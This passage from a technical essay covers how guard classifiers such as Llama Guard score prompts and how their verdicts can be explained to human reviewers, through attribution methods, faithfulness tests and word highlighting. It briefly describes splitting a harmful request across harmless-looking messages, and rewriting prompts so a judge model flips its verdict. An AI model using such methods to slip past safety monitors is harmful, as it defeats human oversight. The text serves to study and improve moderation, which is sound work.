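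A more basic problem is that the judge was also a model, and two guards can make the same mistakes. If both tend to reject prompts containing "kill", replacing that word in "how to kill a mosquito" would turn a rejection into an acceptance and count as a success, although the prompt was harmless from the start. The judge may also accept a rewritten prompt that is still dangerous, and repeated attempts give it more chances to do so. No reviewer took part in the experiment, so it doesn't show whether people would understand the marked words or whether seeing them would help anyone notice a wrong verdict. Lek and colleagues call the rewriting a proof of concept.

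### Do fully generative classifiers avoid shortcuts?

A shortcut is a feature that tends to appear with a label in the training data but isn't a good reason for it. If most training messages that mention cards are scams, a classifier may learn to flag "card" even in an honest landlord's message.

Lek and colleagues expect generative scoring to reduce this problem. They cite Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), who argue in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* that a discriminative classifier stops learning too early. Once a shortcut gives it confident, correct answers on most training examples, it learns little more from them. A fully generative classifier keeps learning from every example because it has to predict every word. Li and colleagues measured how strongly each example still changed the model during training. On examples where the shortcut worked, this effect soon vanished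 for the discriminative classifier but persisted for the generative one.

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion in *Generative vs Discriminative?*. They argue that a generative model, which has to learn everything that goes with a label, will also learn the shortcuts, whereas a discriminative classifier can ignore them.

Both teams tested their classifiers on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. Mentions of groups such as Muslims or gay people are correlated with the labels, so a classifier may rely on them as shortcuts. The researchers divided the comments by label and by group mentioned, and reported accuracy on the subset where the classifier was least accurate. The results below for Kasa and colleagues are from their largest models trained from scratch.

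| Classifier | Li: overall | Li: worst group | Kasa: overall | Kasa: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully generative | 79.8% | 61.4% | 90.0% | 36.7% |
| Verdict-token, trained on text and label | 91.7% | 35.4% | 92.1% | 54.0% |
| Discriminative encoder | 90.6% | 53.3% | 91.9% | 42.2% |

The two studies rank the classifiers in opposite orders on the worst group, perhaps partly because the teams used different measures to choose which version of each model to keep. Li and colleagues used a measure that counts both labels equally, while Kasa and colleagues used one that gives more weight to the common label, "non-toxic". A classifier that flags comments more readily will catch more of the rare toxic ones but make more mistakes overall, which fits the generative result in the first study. Li and colleagues also found that an encoder trained with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments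 reached 58.1% on the worst group and 90.1% overall. Most moderation teams would be better served by this encoder than by a classifier that scores three points higher on the worst group but ten points lower overall.

Kasa and colleagues report that their smallest generative model scored zero on the worst group, which they describe as complete failure. This result is weaker than it looks because the model had probably learned almost nothing, shortcuts included. If 88.6% of the comments were non-toxic, a classifier that gave every comment that label would get the same overall accuracy of 88.6% and F1 of 0.833.

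Their other experiments are more persuasive. In one, they trained two small networks of nearly equal size on artificial data in which a misleading feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. The discriminative network did better on the cases where the feature and the label disagreed. In another, they had a language model rewrite film reviews so that most positive ones were in Gen Z slang and most negative ones in mock-Shakespearean English. At the strongest setting, where style matched sentiment in 90% of training reviews, the fully generative classifier's accuracy on the worst combination of style and sentiment was nearly zero, while BERT's was about 27%.

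In Li and colleagues' artificial data, the generative method did better when the genuine feature was a very reliable guide to the label and worse when they made that feature noisier. This suggests that generative scoring can reduce reliance on shortcuts but doesn't guarantee it. It's unclear how far this applies to LLaDA-Guard, because it has a hybrid loss and its developers adapted a large pretrained model by training a small set of added parameters. Kasa and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not extend to models adapted in this way.

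The dispute affects which words a reviewer sees highlighted. If Li and colleagues are right about a classifier, its highlights should fall more often on the insult or threat and less often on the name of a group. If Kasa and colleagues are right, the group's name may be highlighted because it did influence the verdict, and the reviewer will have to recognise that it is a bad reason for that verdict.

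Highlighting can also miss shortcuts altogether. Suppose a favourable review in mock-Shakespearean English contains "delightful", which is five times as probable under "positive" as under "negative", and 20 old-fashioned words, each 1.2 times as probable under "negative" as under "positive". Together, the old-fashioned words favour "negative" by a factor of 38, so the verdict is "negative" with odds of nearly 8 to 1. Yet the word with the largest individual score is "delightful", which counts against the verdict. An interface that marks only words supporting the verdict would pick a few of the old-fashioned ones almost arbitrarily, and the reviewer would be unlikely to see that the verdict came from the style.

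Designers can check suspicious words before reviewers see them. *UNMASK* (2026) does this with texts that contain a cue but whose correct label contradicts it. For "card", these would be harmless messages that mention cards. If the classifier flags 30 of 200 such messages but 8 of 200 harmless messages without the word, the difference is too large to attribute to chance, and "card" is probably acting as a shortcut. The check needs correctly labelled texts and a list of words to test, which could sensibly start with the words the interface highlights most often.

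## Guard models that answer "safe" or "unsafe"

Meta's Llama Guard models are verdict-token classifiers. They read a user's prompt or a chatbot's response and write "safe", or "unsafe" followed by codes for the kinds of harm involved. Llama Guard 4, which NVIDIA describes as a 12-billion-parameter model for text and images, has the same kind of output. The output doesn't show which words led to the verdict. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *llama guard* describes software that runs Llama Guard and returns the codes, but no score or marked passages.

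According to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, developers use the probability of the first output token as the probability of "unsafe" and can set a threshold. Scoring individual words takes more work, as it does with any classifier that outputs a verdict token, and the input contains more than the message. The prompt described in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* also lists the harm categories and uses tags to separate its sections, all in ordinary text. An attribution method scores this text too, even though the reviewer never sees it.

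### Explaining the difference between two logits

An attribution explains a number, so the designer first has to choose the number. For a guard, the best choice is usually the difference between the logits of the two verdicts:

s = logit of "unsafe" − logit of "safe"

This is the log-odds of "unsafe". It is the same whether the softmax covers two labels or the whole vocabulary, because both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels in their ratio.

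A single logit can mislead because some words raise or lower both. Suppose deleting words from the rental message has these effects:

| Message | Logit of "unsafe" | Logit of "safe" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Without "card" | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Without "hold" | 0.4 | −1.1 | 1.5 |

Deleting "card" reverses the verdict, while deleting "hold" leaves it unchanged. Attributions based on the difference between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits reflect this, with 1.7 for "card" and zero for "hold". The "unsafe" logit alone would rank "hold" higher, because deleting it lowers that logit by 1.6, compared with 1.0 for "card". *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025), a survey of interpretation methods, lists such contrastive explanations, which explain why a model chose one output rather than another, among the refinements of gradient methods.

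### Five ways to score the input

The cheapest method is gradient times input. The model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. After a normal run, a backward pass computes the gradient, which is the rate at which s changes as each of these numbers changes. The attribution of token i multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the results:

aᵢ = Σ_d eᵢ_d × ∂s/∂eᵢ_d

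Here eᵢ_d is the d-th number in the embedding of token i. The method's typical failure is saturation. Suppose a score depends only on a number x, rising from 0 to 3 as x goes from 0 to 1 and staying at 3 after that. If x is 2, the gradient is zero and so is the attribution, although x is the only reason the score isn't zero. A guard model's score can saturate in the same way when the text contains more than enough evidence for its answer.

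Integrated gradients addresses this by starting from a baseline input, such as a blank text, and moving to the real one in small steps:

aᵢ = Σ_d (eᵢ_d − bᵢ_d) × average of ∂s/∂eᵢ_d along the path

The baseline embedding is b. In the example, the gradient is 3 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, so the average is 1.5 and the attribution is 2 × 1.5 = 3. With enough steps, the attributions add up to the difference in score between the real text and the baseline.

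The choice of baseline is the weak point, since a blank text may not be neutral. *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* (2026) applied the method to a classifier that labels medical studies as methodologically rigorous or not. The classifier gave a text made only of padding tokens an 11.7% probability of being rigorous, or log-odds of about −2. The attributions therefore explained how a study's score differed from that of a blank text already rated as unlikely to be rigorous.

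Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the score at the output and passes it back through the network, layer by layer. Each unit divides its share among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. The basic rule is:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ ] × Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, xᵢ is the value of unit i in the layer below, and wᵢⱼ is the weight connecting them. If two inputs contribute 6 and 2 to a unit with relevance 4, they receive relevances of 3 and 1. Attention and other parts of a language model need special rules, so developers must adapt the method to each type of model.

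*A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) applied gradient times input and relevance propagation to several language models. The highest relevance scores often went to structural tokens, such as the marker for the start of the text, rather than to the content. The models' internal processing depends on these tokens, but highlighting them would be useless to a reviewer. A designer can discard every score outside the message, but the remaining scores then account for only part of the verdict.

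Leave-one-out needs no access to the model's internals. For a guard, the software deletes words only from the message and keeps the rest of the prompt. As the stroke example showed, the method fails when several words each suffice for the verdict. Shapley values handle this case by averaging a word's effect over every possible set of the other words:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ s(S with i) − s(S) ]

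The message has n words, S is a set of its words that excludes word i, and |S| is the size of S. Suppose s is 3 if a message contains "card", "number" or both, and 0 otherwise. In a message with both words, leave-one-out gives each word zero because s stays at 3 when either is removed. With Shapley values, each word gets 3 when it comes before the other and 0 when it comes after, which averages to 1.5.

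But most of these partial messages are fragments like "your will flat", so the scores partly reflect how the guard reacts to nonsense. An exact calculation is also impractical for all but the shortest messages. Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, put the number of model calls for SHAP, a common approximation, at 100 to 1,000 per text. The table compares the number of calls for a 30-word message.

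| Method | Runs of the guard |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 forward and 1 backward |
| Relevance propagation | 1 forward and 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients | typically 16 to 32 forward and backward |
| Leave-one-out | 31 forward |
| Shapley values, exact | about 1.07 billion forward |
| Shapley values, approximate | 100 to 1,000 forward |

The model already computes attention weights, which could serve as word scores, but they don't measure how much each token affects the verdict. Each attention head takes a weighted average of vectors from the tokens. A token's weight is its vector's share of that average, and it doesn't indicate what the vector contains or whether it pushes the verdict towards "safe" or "unsafe". A token with a weight of 0.6 whose vector would change s by 0.1 contributes 0.06, while a token with a weight of 0.1 whose vector would change s by 5 contributes 0.5.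 Attention weights are also never negative, so they cannot distinguish evidence for the verdict from evidence against it. And a large model has many heads in many layers, each with its own weights.

### Verdicts that come with categories

When a guard outputs "unsafe, S1, S3", the logit difference at the first token explains only the "unsafe" label, not the categories. A moderator who handles one kind of harm may need to know why the guard output S3, and that requires a score for S3.

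Praharaj and Kasundra (2025), in *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers*, compared three ways of getting a confidence score for each category. Suppose the first token is "unsafe" with probability 0.8. If it is, the next code is S1 with probability 0.7 or S3 with probability 0.3, and after S1 the model adds S3 with probability 0.6.

The conditional probability of S3 is the probability of that code at the point where the model writes it, which is 0.6 in "unsafe, S1, S3". The joint probability covers the whole output up to that point: 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.34. The marginal probability adds up every output that contains S3, including the ones the model didn't write:

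p(S3) = 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.58

Moderators can answer their question using only the marginal probability, because the other two scores depend on the order in which the guard lists the codes. There were too many possible outputs to cover them all, so the researchers followed only likely continuations and limited their length. They measured how reliably each score ranked texts that belonged in a category above texts that didn't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For Llama Guard 3, the marginal probability reached 0.906 on about 2,300 synthetic texts, compared with 0.777 for the other two. On BeaverTails, an existing safety dataset, it reached 0.805, compared with 0.640. The gains for Llama Guard 2 were smaller.

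Praharaj and Kasundra did not compute word scores. A designer could do so by deleting each word and recording the change in the log-odds of S3, but every deletion would require a new search through possible outputs. The list of categories is ordinary text in the prompt, so the designer could instead list only S3 and explain the first token of the new verdict, which might take less computation. The guard could behave differently with a shorter list, though, so the designer would need to compare the two verdicts.

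### Do the marked words matter to the model?

Researchers usually test the faithfulness of word scores by removing the marked words and by keeping nothing else. The two measures are:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the marked words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(marked words alone)

Here p is the probability of the original verdict. Suppose the guard gives the rental message a 0.82 probability of "unsafe", 0.40 when "card" and "number" are removed, and 0.75 when only those two words are kept. Comprehensiveness is then 0.82 − 0.40 = 0.42, and sufficiency is 0.82 − 0.75 = 0.07. Good highlights have high comprehensiveness and, on this definition, low sufficiency.

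Both measures rely on texts with words removed. A softer version keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, so a token with a score of 0.9 stays nine times out of ten. It then measures how far the model's output probabilities move, on a scale where higher is better for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this version flawed because a method that gives higher scores on average keeps more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and achieved a sufficiency of 0.132, while integrated gradients kept 18 words and achieved 0.089.

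Their correction raises each method's scores to a single power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and average the results into one number. They tested eight methods this way on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Both are decoder-only models, the left-to-right kind of language model that Llama Guard is built on. The five datasets covered film reviews, yes-or-no questions and text generation.

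The results are not encouraging. On sufficiency, the methods averaged 0.459 to 0.505 on one model, against 0.427 for random scores, and 0.419 to 0.467 on the other, against 0.365. On comprehensiveness, three of the eight methods, including attention, did worse than random scores on one model. On the other, the methods ranged from 0.490 to 0.520, against 0.499 for random scores, and attention did only slightly better than random.

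Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with a form of attention, scored best on comprehensiveness for both models, but no method was clearly best on sufficiency. In one negative review, Grad-ELLM marked the whole phrase "very little positive", while other methods tended to mark "positive" or other isolated words nearby.

Most methods beat random scores only when the expected share of the text kept or removed was above one half. An interface that marks three words in a 30-word message highlights only a tenth of the text. The methods may do poorly at small shares because they rank the top words in the wrong order, or because the models cannot do the task without more context. The test used general-purpose models and measured changes across the whole vocabulary instead of the difference between two verdicts, so the methods might work better on guard models. Until someone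 runs the test on guard models, designers have little reason to assume that the three highest-scoring words matter most.

Two methods can also be about equally faithful and still mark different words. In the medical study, the researchers measured faithfulness by masking tokens from the highest score down and averaging the change in the classifier's probability. SHAP scored 0.222 and integrated gradients 0.225, but the correlation between their word scores was only 0.37. A reviewer could therefore see different highlights for the same verdict depending on which method the designer chose.

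### A guard trained to mark words

A guard can learn to mark words as well as classify the text, instead of calculating word scores after the verdict. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, February 2026) describes such a guard, LEG, a discriminative classifier with two heads on one encoder. One head classifies the prompt and the other labels each token safe or unsafe, so a single pass produces both the verdict and the highlights. The largest version has 304 million parameters and takes about 15 milliseconds per prompt, roughly a quarter of the time the smallest Llama Guard 3 needs.

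The training labels for words came from GPT-4o-mini. In separate queries, the researchers asked it why a prompt was safe and why the same prompt was unsafe. They used the answers only if they contradicted the wrong suggestion and agreed with the right one, and kept only the words identified in both. For "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data", they kept "hack" and "steal personal data".

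LEG's word labels score much better than SHAP's, with an F1 of 79.6 against 45.9 on AEGIS2.0, one of three safety datasets. However, this comparison is weak evidence of faithfulness, because GPT-4o-mini also supplied the correct answers for the test. LEG learned to imitate GPT-4o-mini's labels, while SHAP is meant to describe a classifier's behaviour, whether or not GPT-4o-mini would have chosen the same words.

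One person marked the unsafe words in 50 prompts from each dataset. For agreement with these marks, the largest LEG scored 66.1, 58.4 and 50.4, while GPT-4o-mini, when simply asked for the unsafe words, scored 53.3, 54.9 and 51.0. Many differences between GPT-4o-mini's training labels and the person's marks were about where a phrase ends, such as "kill" or "kill someone". Because only one person marked the prompts, there is no way to know how often two people would have agreed.

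The faithfulness test masked the words that LEG labelled unsafe with the highest confidence. The table shows the F1 score of the largest LEG model's verdicts when it was trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Dataset | Full prompt | One word masked | Three words masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 87.8 | 66.1 | 37.8 |
| ToxicChat | 79.8 | 70.9 | 56.8 |
| WildGuardMix | 88.0 | 83.9 | 77.7 |

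The highlighted words clearly matter to the verdict on AEGIS2.0, but much less on WildGuardMix. Islam and Surdeanu did not mask randomly chosen words for comparison, so some of each drop may come from damage to the text. The design also doesn't guarantee that the highlights are faithful. The two heads share an encoder, but the verdict does not depend on the word labels, so the guard could mark words for reasons unrelated to its verdict. A reviewer would see highlights that resemble the words GPT-4o-mini would choose, and these would look plausible even when the verdict rests on something else.

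### Asking the model to name its own words

The simplest approach is to ask the model which words led to its answer. This takes one extra request and works with models whose internals are secret. It may not work with guard models, which are trained to give verdicts rather than answer questions, so most of the evidence comes from general-purpose models.

Brandl and Eberle asked four such models to classify texts and then to quote the parts that supported their answers. They measured agreement with human choices using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 on English film reviews and between 0.12 and 0.24 on claims about climate change. On news articles about forced labour, it was between 0.21 and 0.48 for signs of excessive overtime, which tend to involve words like "hours" and "day", but never exceeded 0.17 for abuse of vulnerability.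 Agreement was highest where obvious keywords determine the answer, and reviewers need the least help in those cases.

Self-named words scored better on faithfulness than gradient methods, but much of the advantage came from how the words were ranked. The researchers masked words and measured the change in the probability difference between the right answer and the alternative. Masking the self-named words produced the steepest drop, especially in the first 5 to 10% of the text. But the models had supplied these words without a ranking, so the researchers ordered them by testing which ones had the largest effect, while the gradient methods had to rely on their own rankings. When the self-named words were in random order, the advantage was much smaller. A model can thus supply a good list of candidates, but an interface that marks only three words would still need something like leave-one-out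 to choose among them.

Brandl and Eberle requested explanations only after correct answers, so their results don't show reviewers how models explain wrong answers.

Tan and colleagues tested whether replacing the words a model named as important could reverse its verdict on a review. They masked those words and asked the model to fill the gaps so that the review's sentiment changed. When GPT-4o named the three most important words, this worked for 93% of short product reviews, 81% of single sentences from film reviews and 44% of full-length film reviews. The last two figures rose to 83% and 46% when the model first wrote a version of the review with the opposite sentiment. Reversal was made easier because the model could insert short phrases and three words are more than a quarter of an average product review. There was no trial on random words for comparison, so these figures probably overstate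 how important the named words were.

Language models are also poor at estimating how much each word matters to another classifier. In the medical study, GPT-4o could mask any tokens, check how the classifier's probability changed, and assign importance scores. It got only 0.025 to 0.029 on the test where SHAP and integrated gradients got 0.22, and it cost much more to run.

For a reviewer checking false alarms, the worst error is identifying evidence where there is none. In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) asked chat models to identify the parts of a conversation that had led to an unsafe response. In conversations with no annotated evidence, the models still identified evidence 99% of the time.

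### Evidence spread over a conversation

People sometimes get a chatbot to help with something harmful by splitting the request into several messages that each look harmless. The last message may be "Now put those steps together". Highlighting words in that message alone would not show a reviewer the problem.

Subramanian and colleagues trained a separate model, MTAG-Probe, to mark the relevant user messages and the words within them. To create training labels, they replaced a passage with neutral text, replayed the conversation, and counted the passage as evidence if the chatbot's behaviour became much safer. Two people read the 182 unsafe test conversations without seeing the labels, and both considered the outcome at least partly unsafe in only 117. In 116 of these, the probe marked at least one message that each person considered essential. Leave-one-out, applied to whole messages, did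 so in 83.

Deleting the marked words also changed the verdicts of guards that were not used in training. The researchers took conversations from another dataset, Geometry, and deleted 15% of the user's words in each. The table shows how often a verdict changed from unsafe to safe.

| Words deleted | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by MTAG-Probe | 50.6% | 28.7% |
| Chosen at random | 17.7% | 15.2% |
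| From a list of risky terms | 7.2% | 7.0% |

Unlike the LEG test, this one has a random control, and the gap between the highlights and the control is large. But the test is limited to conversations that each guard had flagged, and Llama Guard flagged only 926 of the 8,057 harmful ones. The highlights also come from the probe, not the guard. They identify words that often affect Llama Guard's verdicts but don't show how it reached a particular one.

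Much of the benefit came from finding the right messages. On the researchers' own test conversations, deleting the marked words changed 48.4% of the probe's verdicts. Deleting equally long passages at random positions in the same messages changed 44.0%, and deleting words only from the last message changed 2.2%. For long conversations, marking whole messages might therefore work nearly as well, and a reviewer can read those in context.

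Gradient methods did badly at finding passages within messages. Integrated gradients scored 82.5 and gradient times input scored 85.0, compared with 98.8 for the probe and about 82.4 expected from random ranking. The gradient methods had to explain the probability of a chatbot's entire unsafe response, which is harder than explaining the difference between two verdict tokens.

The probe made fewer unsupported marks than the chat models but still made many. It marked at least one message as evidence in 42% of 587 harmless conversations designed to sound dangerous, where a reviewer most needs to recognise a false alarm.

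## From subword scores to a few marked words

Classifiers score subwords, so the software has to combine those scores into scores for the whole words that people read. It then has to choose which words to mark, because an interface has room to mark only a few. How it does each step can change what a reviewer sees, even when the classifier and its classification of the text stay the same.

An invented sales listing reads, "Not a replica bag. Counterfeiters cannot copy this genuine stitching." A fully generative classifier labels it "counterfeit" rather than "authentic" with log-odds of +0.4, a probability of 0.60. Each score below is a log-likelihood ratio, and positive scores favour "counterfeit". If the two labels are equally common, the scores add up to the log-odds.

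| Word | Score |
|---|---|
| Not | −0.3 |
| a | 0.0 |
| replica | +0.7 |
| bag | −0.1 |
| Counterfeiters | +0.9, −0.2, +0.8 |
| cannot | −0.2 |
| copy | +0.2 |
| this | 0.0 |
| genuine | −0.8 |
| stitching | −0.6 |

"Counterfeiters" has three scores because the tokeniser splits it into "Counter", "feit" and "ers".

### Sum, maximum or mean

Combining subword scores into one word score is called pooling. The choice of rule decides which word in the listing comes first:

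| Pooling rule | Counterfeiters | replica | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.5 | 0.7 | Counterfeiters |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.7 | Counterfeiters |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.7 | replica |

Summing subword scores is the right rule when they are parts of a total, as log-likelihood ratios and Shapley values are. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds up Shapley values within each word for this reason. *DePass* (2025) describes an attribution method whose scores add up to the model's logit, and shows how the score for "Catalonia" can be split between "Catal" and "onia". Summing the scores gives the word's whole contribution, however many pieces it has.

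The maximum is useful for checking whether any part of a word scored high. Researchers often use it to compare a model's scores with words that people have marked. *Learning to Explain* (2026) does this so that differences in how methods split words don't affect the comparison. But the maximum still depends on the split. If the tokeniser cut "replica" into pieces scoring +0.3 and +0.4, its maximum would drop to 0.4 while its sum stayed at 0.7. The maximum also ignores evidence against the verdict. If "feit" scored −2.0, the sum for "Counterfeiters" would be −0.3, slightly against the verdict, but its maximum would still be 0.9.

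The mean gives the score of a typical piece of the word. This makes sense for confidence scores in speech recognition, and *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (2026) uses the mean to correct for word length and to estimate what proportion of a word's tokens are right. The mean makes less sense for evidence, because it lowers a word's rank just for having more pieces. Tokenisers tend to split rare words, misspellings and brand names, which may be the words a moderator needs to see.

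Few studies compare pooling rules directly, and most of those concern words that a model writes rather than words it reads. *Pisets* (2026), which uses probabilities from the speech recogniser Whisper to mark uncertain words in transcripts, found that the minimum and the sum of the log-probabilities worked about equally well and that both beat the mean. This is plausible because one doubtful subword makes the whole word doubtful. The sum also has a clear meaning because it is the log-probability of the whole token sequence, as *An evaluation of word-level confidence estimation for end-to-end automatic speech recognition* (2021) notes. For input scores, *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) found the same overall trend with the sum and the maximum, but it pooled tokens into whole examples in a prompt rather than into words.

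Gradient methods need an even earlier pooling step, because they start with a score for every number in a subword's embedding. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, tested two ways of combining these numbers. They gave a model English sentences and their translations, and measured the correlation between the scores of matching words. For gradient times input, the correlation was 0.06 when they took the mean and 0.72 when they took the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squares). The L2 norm is never negative, though, so it can't separate evidence for a verdict from evidence against it, and an interface that colours both would have to give up this apparent gain in faithfulness.

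Leave-one-out can avoid pooling subword scores by deleting whole words. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* does this because the models it compares split text in three incompatible ways, and a blood pressure reading such as "68/40" can become several tokens. It deletes words instead of replacing them with a mask symbol because left-to-right models never saw that symbol in training.

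### The probability of a whole word

Adding up log-probabilities to score a word is flawed in many left-to-right models, including the GPT family, because their tokenisers mark where a word begins, usually with a leading space, but not where it ends. The next token after "replica" could be "s", making "replicas", so the probability of the "replica" token covers every word that begins with those letters.

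Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derive the correction:

p(word | earlier words) = p(its subwords | earlier words) × B_after / B_before

B is the probability that the next token starts a new word or ends the text. B_before and B_after are its values just before and just after the word. For example, if the token for "replica" has a probability of 0.010, and B_after is 0.6 and B_before is 1, then the probability of the complete word is 0.006. The model already computes these numbers, so the correction needs no extra pass.

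The correction can greatly change a single word's probability. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, studied why speech translation models choose masculine or feminine forms. In one sentence, the model had translated "student" as the feminine "studentessa", which the tokeniser splits into "studente" and "ssa". Without the correction, the masculine "studente" had a probability of 0.908, higher than the 0.899 for "studentessa". The correction lowered the probability of "studente" to 0.004.

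Such reversals were rare, with fewer than ten in the data. Conti and colleagues also checked whether the correction helped them find the parts of the recording that determined the gender. They removed the highest-ranked parts and counted how often the translation switched gender. The corrected and uncorrected probabilities gave similar results, while averaging the log-probabilities did worse for French.

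In a fully generative classifier, the correction also applies to the ratio between the two labels. Let dₖ be the log-ratio of B under "counterfeit" to B under "authentic", measured just after word k:

corrected score of word k = raw score + dₖ − dₖ₋₁

Each d appears twice, once added to a word and once subtracted from the next. When the software adds up all n words, the terms in the middle cancel:

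sum of corrected scores = sum of raw scores + dₙ − d₀

The correction therefore moves evidence between neighbouring words, and the total can change only at the two ends of the text. Suppose that after "replica", a new word follows with probability 0.6 under "counterfeit", where the plural is common, and 0.9 under "authentic". The log-ratio is −0.4. If the boundaries before "replica" and after "bag" favour neither label, the scores change as follows:

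| Word | Raw score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| replica | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| bag | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Both | +0.6 | +0.6 |

The verdict is the same, but "bag" now looks as suspicious as "replica". The raw score of "bag" had also reflected the fact that "replica" was singular, which only became clear at the space before "bag".

The designer also has to decide what counts as a word. If a full stop counts as one, evidence can move onto it, where a highlight would be useless. Attaching punctuation to the word before it is simpler. The first word of a text needs a separate correction because tokenisers often leave out its leading space. Input attributions for a verdict-token classifier need no such correction because they don't come from the probabilities of the input words.

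### Which words to mark

Once every word has a score, the software needs a rule for choosing which words to mark. The table applies several common rules to the listing, using summed scores without the word-probability correction.

| Rule | Words marked |
|---|---|
| Two highest scores | Counterfeiters, replica |
| Scores above 1.0 | Counterfeiters |
| At most 10% of the words | Counterfeiters |
| Peaks above the mean of all scores | Counterfeiters, replica, copy |
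| Peaks above the mean of the positive scores | Counterfeiters |
| Two highest for each label | Counterfeiters, replica; genuine, stitching |

Marking a fixed number of words, known as top-k, keeps the display predictable, but it marks k words even in a text with no real evidence and omits some of the evidence when there is a lot. Marking words that score above a fixed threshold can leave a text unmarked, which is appropriate when nothing in it stands out. However, the threshold has to mean the same thing in every text, and raw likelihood ratios can grow very large in long or repetitive documents.

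A threshold can also adapt to each text. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, tested rules that select peaks, which are tokens that score higher than both neighbours and above a cutoff. Their texts were pairs of sentences in which people had marked about four words on average. When the cutoff was the mean of all scores, six attribution methods selected between 4.5 and 7.3 tokens on average. When it was the mean of only the positive scores, they selected between 3.3 and 4.6.

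Kamp and colleagues also tested the cutoffs by shuffling each method's scores and measuring how often the shuffled version selected the same tokens as the original. A method fails this test if it agrees no better with other methods than with its own shuffled scores, because its selections are then little better than random. All six methods passed when the cutoff was the mean of the positive scores, but two failed when it was the mean of all scores.

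Marking only the peaks leaves out neighbouring words that may belong to the same evidence. For two-word phrases such as "the ships", one gradient method nearly always selected the noun, while another selected "the" about half the time. For three of the methods, about a tenth of the top four tokens were punctuation. The methods agreed more when the researchers compared phrases instead of tokens, which is a reason to mark "the ships" as a unit. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) found that attribution methods have built-in biases towards certain words and positions, so a high rank can come from the method instead of the classifier.

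A cap on the share of marked text prevents long documents from having too many highlights. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) marked about 10% of each text and asked people to classify it. One group saw marked words, another marked sentences, and a third no highlights.

| Highlights | Film reviews | Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 62% |
| Words | 80% | 61% |
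| Sentences | 84% | 65% |

People classified film reviews well unaided, and were less accurate with either kind of highlight. When they had to spot promotional writing in Wikipedia articles, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Sentence highlights did better than word highlights in both tasks, but neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A 10% cap therefore doesn't ensure that highlights help.

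Marking sentences can also change where the reviewer looks. When scores are additive, the software can sum them over a sentence as well as over a word. The first sentence of the listing scores +0.3, and the second scores only +0.1 because "genuine" and "stitching" nearly cancel out "Counterfeiters".

Signed marks use one colour for each label, which makes this conflict visible. Marking "genuine" and "stitching" in a second colour lets a reviewer see why the verdict is close. Marks for "counterfeit" alone make the case look one-sided. Using both colours doubles the number of marks, unless the designer divides the same number between the two labels.

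Asking why a text has one label rather than another may reduce the number of words worth marking. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) had people mark words in 100 short biographies of medical workers. People marked eight words on average when asked why someone was, for example, a surgeon, and four when asked why the person was a surgeon rather than a physician. In the second case, they left out words such as "medical degree" that fit both jobs. Adding a contrast makes little difference to the model's scores when there are only two labels, since evidence for one is already evidence against the other. On film reviews, the words selected with and without an explicit contrast were almost identical.

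### Finding borderline words

The rules above select influential words. Finding borderline words takes extra runs of the classifier. If the verdict is close, by a limit the designer sets, the software deletes each word in turn, with all its subwords, and classifies the shortened text. It marks any word whose removal changes the label.

Subtracting a word's score from the log-odds looks like a shortcut because it needs no further runs of the classifier. The table compares subtraction with rerunning the classifier, using invented values for the new runs.

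| Word removed | Log-odds by subtraction | Log-odds from a new run | Borderline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeiters | −1.1 | −0.9 | Yes |
| replica | −0.3 | +0.4 | No |
| copy | +0.2 | −0.1 | Yes |
| Not | +0.7 | +2.0 | No |

Subtraction gives the wrong result for "replica" and "copy" because the score of each later word depends on the words before it. Removing "replica" makes the mention of counterfeiters more surprising, so the score of "Counterfeiters" rises from 1.5 to 2.2, which offsets the 0.7 lost with "replica". Removing "copy" lowers the score of "genuine" from −0.8 to −1.1, which is enough to change the verdict.

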